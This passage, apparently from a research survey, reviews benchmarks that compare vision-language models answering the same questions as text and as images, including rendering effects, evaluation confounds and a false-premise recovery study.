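For GPT-5, agreement expected by chance is about 53%. Its actual agreement was 62.7%, and its accuracies would have allowed up to 83%. (Tang and colleagues draw their baseline for two equal accuracies, but the calculation here allows them to differ.) The ten points above chance don't necessarily come from a shared understanding of images and text, because some questions are easy in either form.

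Text can be hard for models to read too, because tokenization may split a SMILES string at chemically meaningless points or merge two chess pawns into one token. Tang and colleagues suspected that this lowered the text scores. But when they gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B chess positions split piece by piece, its accuracy hardly changed (54.2% before, 54.0% after). They point out that the model had never trained on text split that way, so the test is inconclusive.

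GPT-5 did best when it had both versions, averaging 85.7%. On networks, it scored 99.9% with both versions but at most 80% with either one alone. The second version adds no information, but the model may use it to check its reading of the first. Few other models gained as much.

### Words turned into pictures

The simplest way to build a matched pair is to save a typed question as a picture. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this with several standard question sets in *Reading, Not Thinking*. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen3-VL-8B got 93.6% right from text and 30.7% from pictures.

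The model could read the pictures, since it got 94.8% right when it first copied out the text and then answered from its own copy in a second call. It wrote far less when answering directly from pictures, averaging 32 characters per answer compared with 617 for typed problems, so it was skipping the working. Sun and colleagues then trained it on pictures of typed problems, paired with its own correct solutions to the typed versions. Its accuracy from pictures rose to 92.7%, although they had left the vision encoder unchanged.

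This may also be why describing the picture first helped GPT-4V so much on word problems. A plain instruction to work step by step might have helped as much.

Accuracy also depends on how the text is rendered. Changing the font shifted accuracy by up to 38 points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports an average gap of 15.2% between questions given as text and questions shown as images, but the gap almost disappeared with large or standard type. A poor score on rendered text may therefore reflect the rendering more than the model's ability.

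van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, removed misreading from the comparison. They asked 15 models to transcribe each picture and counted only the questions that a model had copied without a mistake. All the models had instructions to reason step by step. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to the text, image and mixed versions of 90.7% of the questions, and the weakest model did so for 6.6%. Of the questions that GPT-5-mini could solve in at least one form, it failed 8.7% in another.

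Most of those questions come from public text benchmarks, which models may have seen in training as text but rarely as pictures. To test whether this familiarity explains the gap, van Sprang and colleagues generated new systems of equations. They conclude that familiarity is not the main cause, because models still did better with text. But their results suggest that familiarity matters more than they acknowledge. On average, the 15 models scored 7.5 points higher with text than with pictures on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems derived from GSM8K, but only 1.0 point higher on the new equations, where six models did better with pictures. This evidence is only suggestive, because the new set seems to have just 150 questions and equations are not word problems.

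*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in questions with pictures of what they name. In a question about playing cards, for example, a picture of cards replaces the word. Across 42 models, accuracy fell by an average of 19.6 points. Reasoning models lost 10.1 points and the others 25.5. Accuracy fell much less when the inserted pictures showed the written words instead, so most of the loss came from difficulty recognising the objects.

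The 19.6-point gap is probably too large. Hua and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash had answered correctly as text, which favours text for any model that finds the same questions easy. When they repeated the filtering with GPT-5-mini, the ranking of nine models didn't change, but the second filter has the same bias. The pictures also don't always convey the words they replace. Two people asked to pick each picture's intended concept from four options were right 92% and 89% of the time. Each question has an average of 4.6 words replaced by pictures, so if mistakes are independent, a person would misread at least one picture in over a third of the questions. However, the rest of the sentence will often make the meaning clear, and the researchers checked that Gemini could still answer from captions of the pictures.

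### What else can differ between the two versions

A gap between text and image scores can come from six other differences, and each has a remedy.

- **Information.** In *SynthDocBench* (2026), a baseline that used only text extracted from the pages scored 0.297 on chart questions, compared with 0.457 from the page images. Extracted text has no bar heights, so this was never the same problem. Even FEN records castling rights that a chess board doesn't show. The evaluator should generate both versions from the same data and have people solve each one without seeing the other.
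- **Models.** A text-only model and a VLM differ in more than their input. *MERIT* (2026), a study of questions about tables, gives one trained model the table as text, as an image or as both, and changes nothing else.
- **Familiarity.** If the text version has been on the internet for years, the model may know it by heart. New problems from a generator remove this advantage, as long as the evaluator keeps them unpublished until the test is over.
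- **Prompts.** Qwen2.5-VL-32B got 95% of the GSM8K problems right as text and also when the picture contained both the problem and the instruction. With the problem in the picture and the instruction as text, it got 4.5%. The evaluator should try more than one arrangement and read some of the answers before believing a gap of that size.
- **Token budgets.** An image usually takes up more input tokens than the words it replaces. Hua and colleagues checked this by restoring the words and adding blank white images, which changed accuracy by no more than one point. Output length needs attention too. Both versions should have the same limit, high enough that neither gets cut off, and the same instruction to show the working. Reporting the average length of the answers will reveal a model that skips it.
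- **Answer formats.** A model that reads digits and writes digits has an easier job than one that has to translate colours into digits first. An option letter treats both versions alike. Where the answer has to be a grid, the evaluator can ask for colour names in both runs and give the model the same list of names each time.

A higher score from images than from text deserves the same suspicion. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from text and 77.3% from page images. Sun and colleagues think the reason is that models have trained on many such pages. But they converted only the relevant pages into images, so if the text version contained the whole paper, the model had less to search through when it was given images.

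### The gap in recent models

Hua and colleagues compared their results with those of SEAM for eight models tested on both benchmarks. The models' accuracies on the two benchmarks were strongly correlated, but their gaps between text and image accuracy were not (r = −0.03). A model that loses little accuracy when pictures replace words may still lose a lot on sheet music.

The table gives the difference for a strong model on each kind of material.

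| Material | Model | Text minus image (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Typed questions saved as pictures (four sets) | GPT-5.2 | −0.7 to 1.4 |
| Words replaced by pictures of things | Gemini 3 Flash | 4.2 |
| Chess, chemistry, music and networks | GPT-5 | 17.2 |
| ConceptARC grids | o3, with Python | 46.4 |

The best models now answer nearly as well from images of clean printed text as from the text itself. The gap is larger when the answer depends on exact positions, such as those of cells in a grid or notes on a staff. The last two rows cover models from 2025, and newer ones presumably do better.

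*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to harder material by pairing every figure in a set of competition-level chemistry problems with a written description. GPT-5.6 Sol scores only 23.2% when solving whole problems in one pass. The descriptions state what a competent reader would take from each figure, so they supply some of the chemical interpretation as well as the visual content. A higher score with the descriptions would therefore not prove that a model had only misread the figures.

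A model that can solve a problem from either an image or text may still rely less on the image than on the text. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) put one false sentence at the start of a model's reasoning, for example that a black cap is red, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. They tested ten open models and compared images with text only on questions that a model could answer from either one without the false sentence.

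| Material | Recovered, from the image | Recovered, from text |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50% | 86% |
| Charts | 69% | 79% |
| Mathematics problems | 78% | 87% |

With a harmless sentence in the same place, the models still answered 94% of the photograph questions correctly, so the interruption itself had little effect. They recovered only 47.5% of the time on photograph questions that they normally answered with over 99% confidence, so uncertainty about what they saw does not fully explain their errors.

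The text version makes the conflict easier to notice, since "the cap is black" contradicts "the cap is red" word for word. With a photograph, the model has to look again and put the colour into words before it can compare the two. The results vary between models. Qwen3.6-35B recovered slightly less often with text than with photographs (52% against 59%), while Kimi-VL recovered much more often with text (88% against 20%).

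Lyu and colleagues found that the models that accepted the false sentence still attended to the right object but almost never questioned the claim. Steering more attention to the image did not help. Prompting the models to check the claim made them reject true statements too. Training on examples of recovery worked better, and the improvement carried over to a wording of the false sentence that was not used in training.
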